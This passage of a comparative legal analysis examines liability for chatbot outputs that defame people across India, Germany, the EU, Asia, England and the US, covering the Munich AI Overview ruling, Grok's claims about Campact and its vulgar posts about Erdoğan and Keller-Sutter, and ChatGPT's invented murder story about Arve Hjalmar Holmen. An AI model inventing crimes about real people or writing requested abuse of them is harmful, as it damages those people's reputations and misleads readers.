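A developer does have counterarguments. The Act's definition of an intermediary covers anyone who provides a service for another person's electronic record, and it names search engines as an example. The Act defines third-party information as whatever an intermediary deals with in that capacity, and doesn't explicitly require someone else to have written it. Because the user types the question and receives the answer, a developer could describe itself as processing text on the user's behalf.

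In February 2026 the government gave this argument some support by amending its rules for intermediaries to cover "synthetically generated information". According to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), the rules require intermediaries that offer tools for creating such content to label it prominently and remove it if it is misused. If the supplier of an AI image generator is an intermediary under the rules, the supplier of a chatbot could claim to be one too.

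The argument has two weaknesses. Ministers cannot widen an Act of Parliament by making rules under it, and a company's status as an intermediary under the Act depends on the particular record. A developer may be an intermediary when it hosts a conversation that a user has chosen to share, but not when its model writes a new accusation. Section 79 is better read as not protecting invented text, though no Indian court appears to have decided the point.

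The rules may do little for A. LatestLaws describes synthetic content as audio, visual and audio-visual material that AI has created or altered, so the rules would cover a realistic image of A in handcuffs but apparently not a written sentence about A's conviction. Bar and Bench (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on February 20 and extended intermediaries' existing duties to AI-generated content. The most demanding new duty is to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official demand, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains. A platform can delete a video in that time, but changing what a model tells everyone who asks about A may take longer, unless the developer simply blocks the name.

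### A duty to keep personal data accurate

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 may eventually give A another route. Section 8 requires a company to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if somebody is likely to use it to make a decision that affects the person. A user's decision about whether to hire A fits that description well. But under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the duty takes effect only in May 2027.

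It is also unclear how the duty applies to a sentence that a model generates only when a user asks for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates information that a system generates from information it has collected, because each raises different questions about accuracy. A company can check a stored record before anyone uses it, but it can check a generated answer only by testing the model or screening each reply. The Act's right to correction will probably not help A, because it covers data that a company processes with the person's consent, and A never consented.

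### A and M in India

A has a good civil claim. The developer cannot prove that the conviction exists, A does not have to show serious harm, and Section 79 probably doesn't apply. A may also have a reasonable chance of an injunction before trial if official records contradict the model's claim. A prosecution of the company would be weak unless the model repeated the accusation after a complaint. The user would be easier to prosecute, but only if they had passed the accusation on.

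M, the minister accused of taking a bribe, would probably not get an injunction, because the accusation can't be called palpably false when nobody outside the affair knows what happened. The Chadha order also suggests that judges will be reluctant to order the removal of criticism of politicians, though most of what it protected was satire rather than allegations of crime. To recover damages, M would have to show reckless disregard for the truth. A court might find it reckless to state a disputed allegation as fact without checking it, or it might find no recklessness because nobody at the company had considered the allegation.

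Criminal law gives M more leverage. Once M complained to the developer, it would know what the model was saying and that the claim was harmful, which is all the knowledge that section 356 requires. M can offer only a denial, which would matter in an American case but not here. The developer could not prove the bribe, so it would need to show good faith, which would require an investigation. M may not need to bring the case personally, because a public prosecutor can file the criminal complaint, with the government's approval, when an accusation concerns a minister's public functions. A government can therefore use public money to pursue people who criticise its ministers.

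A more accurate answer would reduce this risk considerably. In *Jawaharlal Darda v. Manoharrao Kapsikar* (1998), a newspaper had accurately reported a minister's statement to a state legislature that named the complainant among people involved in misappropriating public funds. The Supreme Court held that the publishers had acted in good faith and for the public good. The developer could make a similar argument if the model told users who had accused M, where, and that no court or inquiry had found the accusation proved, but not if the model said only that M took a bribe.

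## How do Germany and the European Union treat false outputs about people?

In Germany, A, the accountant with the invented fraud conviction, could probably get a court order forbidding the developer to repeat the accusation, without proving that anyone had been careless. Damages would be harder to win because they require fault. German courts have made at least two such orders against AI companies, in September 2025 and May 2026, but the claimants were companies and an association. Individuals also have rights under European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have decided how that duty applies when a model invents an accusation.

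### The personality right

German courts derived the general personality right from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom. This right protects reputation, among other things. People can enforce it under the Civil Code much as they enforce their rights to health and property. Companies and associations have a narrower version that protects their reputation.

The right has no fixed boundaries, so a court has to weigh it against the speaker's freedom of expression. For a statement of fact, the result depends mostly on whether it is true, and people usually have to put up with damaging statements only if they are true. For an opinion, the court considers how badly it hurts the person and whether it rests on true facts.

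Section 1004 of Germany's Civil Code was written for property owners. If a neighbour's pipe leaks onto someone's land, the owner can demand that the leak be stopped, whether or not the neighbour was careless. Courts apply the same rule to reputation. An injunction concerns the future, and nobody has a legitimate interest in repeating a falsehood, so it does not matter how the first false statement came about. The claimant has to show only that the defendant violated their right and might do so again, and courts presume that risk after one violation. Deleting the statement does not normally remove the risk, but a signed promise to pay a penalty for any repetition does.

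Section 823 of the German Civil Code allows damages for past harm only if the defendant acted intentionally or negligently. For compensation beyond financial loss, the violation must also be serious and no other remedy can be adequate. A claimant who wants money therefore faces much the same problem as a private claimant in the United States.

### An AI Overview about a Munich publisher

Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries an injunction against Google on May 28, though some reports date the ruling to June.

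In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent name changes. It also included a warning to be extremely careful. Six days later a similar search produced a new accusation, about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after supposed telephone calls.

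The model had confused the publisher with other businesses. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning, which was about a different company and did not mention the claimants. Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a note not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

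Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had held that a search engine must act only once it learns of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that an operator can't be expected to investigate pages that strangers wrote. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to an AI Overview, because people can find web pages without one and Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on.

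They concluded that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Most importantly, it made claims that were on none of the linked pages. Google was responsible for the results because it had chosen to offer the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges also noted that the publisher had nobody else to sue, since the linked websites had never made these accusations. This is probably their most persuasive argument, but it covers only claims that the model invents or attaches to the wrong party. If a model accurately summarises a false article, the injured person can still sue whoever wrote it.

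Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete false statement, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made a complete statement, and nothing in its text suggested it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

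The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview only after someone complains, because the publisher had already complained twice. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a court can issue an injunction over an accusation nobody has reported. If a complaint is necessary, though, it doesn't have to reveal an obvious violation, as a complaint about ordinary search results must.

### What Google had to prove, and what the publisher lost

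Because most of the accusations could seriously harm the publisher's business, Google had to show that they were true. It submitted customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The judges said that unverified reviews by unknown people do not establish facts, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. A review site can display such complaints until somebody objects, but the operator of a model that restates them as fact has the burden of proving them.

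Some of the accusations were partly opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. The judges gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. That reasoning overlooks readers' interest in warnings about bad businesses, whether a person or an algorithm writes them. The oversight made no difference in this case, since the warning rested on false factual claims.

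The judges refused to ban two of the claims the publisher objected to. The first was that it worked with a particular debt collection company. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publisher's sworn statement had not addressed it. The second was that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means and used debt collectors. The judges found no such statement in either overview. This is puzzling, because the first overview, reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a "known scheme" of exactly this kind. The judges may have thought that the sentence described the scheme and not the company.

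For each breach of the injunction, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or, failing that, order the detention of its managers. The new overviews did not prevent the injunction, because Google had signed no undertaking and could not rule out that the old accusations would return. The judges also refused to limit the order to Germany. But fault becomes relevant again if the model repeats an accusation, because German courts impose such fines only on a party that was to blame for the breach. A developer could argue that it was not to blame because it had taken every reasonable precaution, but it is unclear how much a court would expect a developer to do.

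Xpert.Digital quotes what is evidently a statement from Google, in which the company disagrees with the ruling and announces an appeal. No decision on an appeal is publicly known. The judgment is an interim one from a court of first instance, which relied on documents and sworn statements without holding a full trial.

### Grok, Campact and a dispute over perfume

An earlier order concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions publicly on the social network X. In August 2025 it replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

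The Hamburg Regional Court (2025) prohibited the statement on September 23. The judges considered it damaging in context, so xAI had to prove it true but submitted nothing. The fact that an AI had written the post did not excuse xAI. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users would, if anything, be more likely to believe them. xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account.

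The order is weaker authority than the Munich judgment because its reasoning is only about a page long and nobody argued the other side. A public post on a company's account is also easier to attribute to the company than an answer in a private chat. But the order shows how little damage German law requires. A false claim about funding was enough, whereas in England Campact would have had to show serious harm to its reputation.

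Berlin Regional Court II (2026) took a more favourable view of AI summaries four days after the Munich ruling. A distributor of branded perfumes had sued Google for trademark infringement after its AI texts directed users to sellers of cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had not used the marks to promote goods of its own. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the judges thought a reasonable user would see the AI texts as a way of finding information on other websites. The texts largely matched the ordinary search results, and each statement had a supporting link.

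SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, considers the two rulings compatible. They do concern different laws, and the Berlin texts contained nothing invented. But the courts made different assumptions about users. The Berlin court assumed that users understand the content comes from elsewhere, while the Munich court assumed that they take it as Google's answer and see no reason to check it. If a higher court prefers the Berlin view, developers will have a better argument that a summary with accurate links is not their own statement.

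Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German decisions as converging on liability. Besides the decisions from Munich and Hamburg, he cites a Frankfurt court that accepted such liability in principle under competition law and an appeal court in Hamm that relied on the law against unfair competition. He does not mention Berlin. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court may soon consider AI-generated statements, though in a case about unfair competition rather than reputation.

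### The European hosting exemption

The European Union also has a safe harbour for services that store other people's content. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which replaced a similar rule from 2000, protects a host from liability for information its users provide, as long as the host does not know that the information is illegal and removes it quickly once it finds out. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026), in *When Hosting Becomes Doing*, explain that the host must also play a neutral role, which courts describe as technical, automatic and passive.

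The Munich judges held that Google could not use the exemption for its overview because it had done more than host content. They also noted that the exemption does not prevent a court from ordering a service to stop a violation. Even a developer that counted as a host could therefore face an injunction, though it might avoid damages.

On June 16, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, narrowed the exemption. The case concerned French rules on age checks for pornographic websites and on driving apps that warn of roadside police checks, not language models. One of the companies, Coyote System, relays alerts from its users. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Information society services* (2026), a service controls information, and so loses the exemption, if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how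 and in which order of priority the service passes that information on.

Knowledge and control are separate tests, according to ACA-Europe's (2026) summary of the ruling. A company that controls information can't rely on the exemption, even if the process is so automated that nobody there learns of the information. This matters for developers, whose most natural excuse is that nobody at the company saw the sentence. A model also seems to have much more influence over an answer it composes than an app has over the alerts it relays.

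The judgment adds little, however, for an invented accusation. As with the American and Indian safe harbours, the exemption probably never covered it, because no user provided the claim. The ruling could matter more when a user pastes in an accusation and asks for a summary, or when a model closely paraphrases a web page. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested that Coyote's algorithm created new information, according to the law firm De Bandt. That reasoning would suit language models better, but the Court based its answer on control.

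Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, stresses that the case was about relayed roadside alerts. The law firm Matheson also reads the ruling narrowly and thinks a platform can still recommend videos based on a user's preferences without losing its exemption from liability. A month after the ruling, the Court decided that Google could not rely on the exemption for YouTube channels whose content it examines before sharing revenue with them.

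In December 2025 the Court held that the hosting exemption could not release Russmedia, which runs a Romanian marketplace, from its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Someone had posted an advertisement there that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photograph and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. A developer that persuaded a court to treat it as a host would still have duties under the GDPR.

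### A duty to be accurate

The GDPR applies to information about living people, whether it is true or false. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate, and a company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Unlike defamation law, this rule covers errors that don't damage a person's reputation, such as a wrong date of birth, and errors that nobody else has read. It can therefore help people who look themselves up and find invented crimes.

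According to Fortune (2025), Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. The chatbot produced a false story in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), he said he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

On March 20, 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model to eliminate inaccurate results. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since made the answers more accurate. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the chatbot no longer repeated the story, but that noyb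 suspected the data behind it was still in the model's training material. But if the model made up the murders, the training text may never have contained them, in which case there would be no false record to delete.

An earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, involved the same difficulty with a trivial error. ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date.

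In a preliminary report on ChatGPT in May 2024, a taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded that the accuracy principle applies to the model's answers about people. It reasoned that users are likely to take those answers as accurate, even though developers do not necessarily train such a model to provide accurate facts. The taskforce also concluded that warning users that answers may be wrong helps them understand the product but does not satisfy the principle.

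The report did not explain what would. If every false sentence about a person broke the law, no current chatbot could operate legally in Europe. The GDPR avoids this by requiring only reasonable steps and by judging accuracy in light of a company's purpose in using the data. Developers can argue that their purpose is to generate plausible text, not to keep records about people, but that argument is weak for a product that answers "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" with a biography. A more defensible position is that developers must use precautions known to work and act quickly on complaints, which would make their duty resemble the one in negligence law.

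Regulators have not settled this. The Irish Data Protection Commission has taken over Holmen's case as lead authority, and noyb still lists it as pending, 20 months after he complained. Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, but for other failings, including training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine. When the Bavarian authority took up the court reporter Martin Bernklau's case with Microsoft, Copilot's accusations stopped for only three days.

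### A and M in Germany

A would have four main options.

| Option | Fault | Must someone else have read the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction under the Civil Code | Not required | Yes |
| Damages under the Civil Code | Intent or negligence | Yes |
| Complaint to a data protection authority | Not required for an order to correct | No |
| Damages under the GDPR | Presumed, but the developer can disprove it | Not necessarily |

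An injunction is A's most promising remedy. A needs evidence that the user received the answer, and the Munich court accepted emails with the overviews attached. The developer can't prove the conviction described in the answer, because it does not exist. A should write to the developer before suing. The developer may sign an undertaking, which could make a lawsuit unnecessary, and the Munich court left open whether it would have ruled the same way without a complaint.

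A could also deal with variations of a false statement more easily than in England, because German courts generally extend an injunction to statements with the same essential content. An order against "A has a conviction for fraud" would probably cover "A was convicted of fraud in 2019", but not a new accusation of theft.

The main uncertainty is which law a court would apply first, because A is a person. The Munich judges noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law and set it aside only because the claimants were companies. A court might therefore start with A's right to erasure under the GDPR. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), which concerned ordinary search results, the Court of Justice held that people who want a link removed must supply evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate. If courts extended that rule to AI answers, a person could face a heavier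 burden than the Munich publisher did. A could meet that burden with an official certificate showing no convictions.

The GDPR may be the better route to compensation. The Court of Justice held in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023) that the law presumes the company's fault, so the developer would have to explain why it was not responsible for the false answer. A would still have to prove an actual loss, such as the client who went elsewhere, and that the answer caused it.

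M, the minister accused of taking a bribe, has no certificate, so a claim under the GDPR rule for search results would probably fail because nobody can show that the accusation is manifestly false. Under the personality right, the developer would have to prove that M took the bribe, which it can't do. German law does let the press report an unproven suspicion of public importance, but only after careful research and without presenting the person as guilty. The statement "M took a bribe" meets neither condition. An answer that describes the accusation as unproven and includes M's denial would avoid presenting M as guilty, but the developer would still have to persuade a court that retrieving and comparing news reports counts as careful research.

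## Where else is defamation a crime, and can a true statement be punished?

In South Korea, Japan and the Philippines, a true statement about a real person can be a crime. As under India's section 356, the speaker may need a public interest or a good motive as well as the truth. Germany punishes damaging claims that nobody can prove. England has abolished criminal defamation, and about a dozen American states keep it within narrow limits. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor is publicly known to have charged anyone over defamatory text that a chatbot wrote, although prosecutors in Switzerland and Turkey have opened investigations.

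| Offence | Who starts a case | What truth does | Maximum penalty | Who can face charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, online defamation | Anyone can report it, but the victim can stop the case | Excuses a statement made mainly in the public interest | 3 years in prison if true, 7 if false | Apparently only a person |
| Japan, defamation | A prosecutor, after the victim complains | Excuses a statement in the public interest; enough by itself if it concerns a public official | 3 years | Only a person |
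| Philippines, online libel | A prosecutor, usually after the victim complains | Excuses a statement made with good motives and for justifiable ends | 8 years | A person or a company |
| Germany, defamation | A prosecutor, usually after the victim complains | Normally a complete defence | 2 years for an unproven public claim, 5 for a deliberate public lie | Only a person, though a company can face a regulatory fine |
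| Turkey, insulting the president | A prosecutor, with the justice minister's permission | Little, because an insult need not state a fact | 4 years, or more if the insult is public | Only a person |
| New Hampshire, criminal defamation | Police or a prosecutor | Complete defence | A $1,200 fine for an individual | A person or, in principle, a company |

### True statements in South Korea

Article 307 of South Korea's *Criminal Act*, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, sets a maximum of two years in prison for publicly stating a true fact that damages someone's reputation, and five years for a false one. Article 310 excuses a true statement made solely for the public interest. Penalties are higher for online statements under the *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection* (the Network Act), published by the Ministry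 of Government Legislation, but that law applies only when the purpose is to disparage the victim.

Judges read "solely" as "mainly", according to *Criminal Defamation via Truthful Statements Under Korean Law* (2026), a guide to the case law. They consider whether the victim is a public figure, whether the fact is of public concern, how much the speaker revealed, and why. One court found that telling the members of a cooperative about its head's criminal record served the public interest. Another refused the exception to a defendant whose main purpose was to disparage somebody by drawing attention to a criminal record. Both cases involved the same kind of fact, but they differed in audience and motive.

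A statement can be public even if only one person receives it, as long as that person might pass it on. A court could treat a chatbot's answer to a single user as public, though no court is known to have considered this. The developer has a better defence under the purpose requirement, because its staff had never heard of the person and did not want to disparage them. A user who posts the answer during a quarrel with that person does not have this defence.

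In South Korea, people other than the victim can report defamation. Asia Business Daily describes a man who was fined 700,000 won after a celebrity's fans reported him. He argued that outsiders should not be able to start such a case, but the Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 2021.

### Japan and the Philippines

Article 230 of Japan's Penal Code makes defamation a crime whether the damaging fact is true or false. The defendant escapes punishment by proving that the fact is true, that it concerns a matter of public interest, and that the main purpose was to benefit the public. If the claim is about a public official, proof of truth is enough.

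In Japan, a defendant whose statement was false can still avoid conviction by showing reliable grounds for believing it was true. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to relax this standard for a man who had used his website to accuse a restaurant company of having links to a cult. A lower court had reasoned that people put less trust in what individuals write online, but the Supreme Court said that readers do not necessarily discount such information. It would probably respond similarly to a developer who argued that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes.

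The Philippine Revised Penal Code defines libel to include accusing someone of a vice or defect, "real or imaginary", and presumes malice even if the accusation is true. The Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 raises the maximum prison sentence for online libel from a little over four years to eight. The Supreme Court has since held that judges may impose a fine instead. A company can also be fined if one of its leaders committed the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision made the offence possible.

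In 2020 a Manila court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of online libel over an article published months before the online libel law took effect. Her website had corrected a spelling mistake in the article in 2014, and the court treated the corrected version as a new publication. On that reasoning, each new answer from a chatbot would surely be a new publication. But in 2014 the Philippine Supreme Court had limited online libel to the original author of a post, and it is unclear who the author is when a model writes the words.

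### Germany, England and the United States

Section 186 of the German criminal code punishes a damaging claim of fact unless it is demonstrably true, even if the speaker believed it. A user who posts that M, the minister, took a bribe could therefore commit an offence, because nobody can prove the claim. The code does protect some statements made for a legitimate interest. Section 187 covers deliberate lies, and section 188 raises the penalties for some attacks on politicians. Companies can't be criminally liable under German law, so the court reporter Martin Bernklau's complaint about Copilot needed a human suspect.

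Parliament abolished criminal libel in England and Wales from January 2010. The offence had largely fallen out of use, and ministers said that other governments were citing it to justify their own laws.

In the United States, the main limit on criminal defamation comes from *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964). Jim Garrison, the district attorney in New Orleans, had accused local judges of laziness and taking too many holidays. Louisiana convicted him under a law that allowed the state to punish true statements if the speaker acted out of ill will. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may not punish true criticism of how officials do their jobs, and may punish false criticism only if the speaker acted with actual malice. The justices left open what a state may do about purely private libels.

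New Hampshire's surviving offence requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. Police in Exeter used it in 2018 to arrest Robert Frese, who had written online that their chief was covering up for a corrupt officer. They dropped the charge after the state's lawyers found no evidence that he knew the claim was false, but a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022. The knowledge requirement protects a developer as much here as in a civil case, at least until someone complains that a statement is false.

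### Two investigations of Grok

Article 299 of Turkey's penal code makes it a crime to insult the president. Between 2014 and 2020, prosecutors opened about 160,000 investigations under it and courts convicted nearly 13,000 people, many of them for posts on social media. In July 2025, Grok produced vulgar replies about President Erdoğan on X. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a court blocked some of the content and that Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. The case rested on about 50 posts, according to a law professor quoted in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban*. No resulting charges are publicly known.

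On March 10, 2026, an X user asked Grok to "roast" Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, in vulgar language. Grok did so and offered to write something more extreme, according to Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026). Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult. The complaint named "persons unknown" because nobody could identify the user, as Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok's Sexist Outburst* explains. She also asked the prosecutor to consider whether X was responsible. Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint* reports that prosecutors in Bern have opened an investigation.

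In World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok*, a professor at the University of St. Gallen said the user was the most likely person to face prosecution. That seems right, because the user wanted the insult that Grok produced. X would be harder to prosecute. Swiss law allows a company to be punished for an offence committed in its business if its poor organisation makes it impossible to identify the individual responsible, but a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody inside the company committed an offence.

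Both investigations concern abuse that users requested, so they may not settle what happens when someone asks a neutral question and the model invents a crime.

### An old conviction, reported accurately

In the Indian example, a model accurately told a user about A's 30-year-old conviction for a small theft. Suppose the user was a curious neighbour.

This is not a crime in the United States. New Hampshire punishes only statements the speaker knows are false, and in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) the Supreme Court protected accurate reports of public court records. It is not a crime in England either, but A might have a civil claim. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after some years, and truth is then no defence if the claimant proves the publisher acted out of malice. A would struggle to prove malice against a company that had never heard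 of A, but might succeed against a neighbour who posted the answer to embarrass A.

German criminal law treats a final conviction as proof that the accusation is true, so the developer would normally be safe from prosecution. A could still rely on the personality right. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped a television documentary about the murder of four soldiers at Lebach because it named and showed an accomplice who was about to leave prison. The judges accepted that the film was accurate, but held that the accomplice's chance of returning to society outweighed the public's interest. The public's interest in a theft from 30 years ago would be much weaker.

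Japan's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1994, when it upheld damages against an author whose book revealed a man's conviction more than 12 years after his trial. The man had moved to Tokyo and found work, and the people around him did not know about his past. A criminal case over the answer about A would depend on whether telling the neighbour served the public interest, and it would be hard to argue that it did.

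South Korea's Constitutional Court is considering this question. In 2023, two reporters for the broadcaster KBS covered a businessman's past convictions in a documentary. The report was factual, but an appeal court ordered each of them to pay him 10 million won for disclosing his criminal history. According to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court to Hear Journalists' Petition Over Defamation Liability for Reporting Facts* (2026), the Constitutional Court sent the reporters' challenge to its full bench in June. It will consider what counts as the public interest and how to weigh press freedom against personal rights when a report discloses convictions without naming the person. No decision is publicly known. If journalists can be held liable for reporting a businessman's convictions, the public-interest exception is unlikely to protect a chatbot that names a private person to a neighbour.

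As in India, an accurate answer can therefore still be unlawful. Better search may even increase the risk, because a model can find a report in a local newspaper's archive that the neighbour would never have looked for. Hedging does not help, because the problem is that the fact is true and private, and expressing doubt about it would only make the answer less accurate.

The public-interest exceptions are also difficult to turn into a rule for a model, because they depend on who is asking, why, and how they will use the answer. A neighbour can claim to be hiring A to look after money, and the model has no way to check. A model can more easily judge how old and how serious the offence is, whether A has a public role, and whether the user's question calls for mentioning the offence. Whether a developer should follow such laws in every country is a separate question.

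### Should defamation be a crime?

International human rights bodies object most strongly to prison. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, advised states to consider decriminalising defamation and concluded that imprisonment is never an appropriate penalty. The same year, it applied this view to the case of Alexander Adonis, a Philippine radio broadcaster who had spent almost two years in prison for reporting a congressman's alleged affair. The European Court of Human Rights does allow prison for press offences, but only in exceptional cases, such as incitement to violence, as it ruled in *Cumpănă and Mazăre v. Romania* (2004).

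Opponents of criminal defamation mainly argue that the threat of prison silences true statements as well as false ones. A reporter with a true story may drop it if a mistake in proving it could lead to prison, and officials who dislike a story often have influence over the people who decide whether to prosecute. Turkey's figures on cases of insulting the president show how widely such laws can be used. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights told Turkey to bring Article 299, which makes insulting the president a crime, into line with the right to free speech.

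Defenders of criminal penalties base their case first on dignity. *Crimes Against Reputation in South Korea* (2013) gives the example of someone who learns that a neighbour is gay or has committed adultery. Knowing this does not give them the right to tell everybody, and the harm is no smaller because the statement is true. A civil court can award money afterwards but can't make the fact private again. The victim must also identify an anonymous poster in order to sue, whereas in a criminal case the police can do this.

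South Korea's Constitutional Court accepted much of this in February 2021, when it upheld the offence of defaming someone with true facts by five votes to four. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Criminal defamation by facts law held constitutional*, the majority thought that the internet had made reputations more vulnerable and that the public-interest exception left enough room for free speech. It also considered civil damages too weak a deterrent because South Korean courts could not award punitive damages.

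That last reason is now weaker. Changes to the Network Act that took effect in July 2026 allow courts to order some publishers to pay up to five times the damage. But BKL's *Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025), a law firm's summary, indicates that the higher damages apply to defamation only if the statement is false, so they don't help someone whose true secret has spread online.

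The dignity argument is persuasive for secrets such as a person's sexuality or health, but it is a poor reason to punish every damaging truth, and it does not explain why the punishment should include prison. The four dissenting judges would have confined the offence to facts about private life. Even that limit can be hard to apply, as the "Bad Fathers" case showed. Gu Bon-chang helped run a website that published the names, photographs and workplaces of parents who did not pay child support. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the site had revealed too much, although the debts were real and the children needed the money.

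BKL reports that South Korean lawmakers discussed the dissenters' narrower version while drafting the Network Act changes but kept the existing offence. A bill introduced on June 30, 2026 would end criminal punishment for true statements online, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on decriminalisation of true-fact defamation* (2026). It is not known to have passed.

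## Whose law applies when an answer crosses a border?

Suppose A, the accountant with the invented fraud conviction, lives in Mumbai. A user in London who is considering hiring A asks an American company's chatbot about A and reads about the conviction. A could probably sue in London under English law, but might never collect the damages in the United States. Whether A could sue in Mumbai is less clear, because A knows of no one there who has read the chatbot's claim.

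A cross-border defamation case raises four questions: which court may hear it, which country's law that court applies, where its order applies, and whether courts in places where the model's developer has assets will enforce the judgment. The answers can involve different countries. A judge in London may have to apply Indian law to part of a claim, and a German judge may forbid a statement worldwide without being able to make an American company obey.

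### Which court may hear the case?

Courts generally treat an online statement as published where someone reads it. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), a Melbourne businessman sued in Australia over an article that an American company had put on servers in New Jersey. The High Court of Australia rejected the company's argument that it could be sued only where it had uploaded the article, because a person's reputation suffers where readers download the words. In A's case that place is London, wherever the developer's computers are.

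English judges once readily accepted cross-border defamation cases. In 2005 one awarded damages against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author, over a book that had sold 23 copies in England. Critics called this "libel tourism", and Parliament responded with section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013 (Hutcheon, 2017). Under that section, now headed *Action against a person not domiciled in the UK*, an English court cannot hear a claim against a foreign defendant unless, of all the places where the statement was published, England and Wales is "clearly the most appropriate place" to sue. Defendants in the European Union were originally exempt. A post-Brexit change, *Amendment of primary legislation*, ended the exemption, so a developer's Irish subsidiary now has the same protection as its American parent.

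The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a statement published 100,000 times in Australia and 5,000 times in England, which would be a good reason to hear the case in Australia. A court can also consider where the damage occurred, which readers the publisher targeted, and whether the claimant would get a fair hearing elsewhere. In *Wright v Ver* (2020), Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, sued over social media posts by Roger Ver, a US-born businessman living in Japan. Law Gazette reports that the Court of Appeal agreed that England was not the right place to sue. According to Nelsons' *Jurisdiction In Defamation Cases*, the court replaced a two-stage test with the single question in the Act.

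If the London user is the only reader, the accusation was published only in England, and A passes the test easily. A's case for suing in London gets weaker as the number of people in India who have read the accusation rises. A needs only a "good arguable case" on this point, according to Hill Dickinson's *Jurisdiction issues in defamation claims*, but the developer holds the records of where its users were.

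Differences in wording can also work against A. Section 9 covers any statement that conveys substantially the same imputation. If 10,000 people in India read answers saying that A was convicted of fraud in 2019, a court would count all those answers when it compared the two countries, even if their wording varied. But A might be unable to combine differently worded answers in England to prove serious harm.

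Northern Ireland has no serious harm test, but its 2022 law contains the same restriction on foreign defendants, as the official note on *Section 6* explains, and no one there is known to have read the answer about A. A claimant could avoid these restrictions by suing a British company that helped to build the model, such as Google's London-based DeepMind, but would have to show that the company was itself a publisher.

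The European Union's rules make it easier to sue at home. In *eDate* (2011), the Court of Justice held that victims of online statements can claim for all their damage either where the publisher is established or where they have their "centre of interests", which is usually where they live. They can also sue in any member state where people could read the statement, but only for the damage done there. If A lived in Munich and the developer's Irish company ran the chatbot, A could bring the whole claim in Germany.

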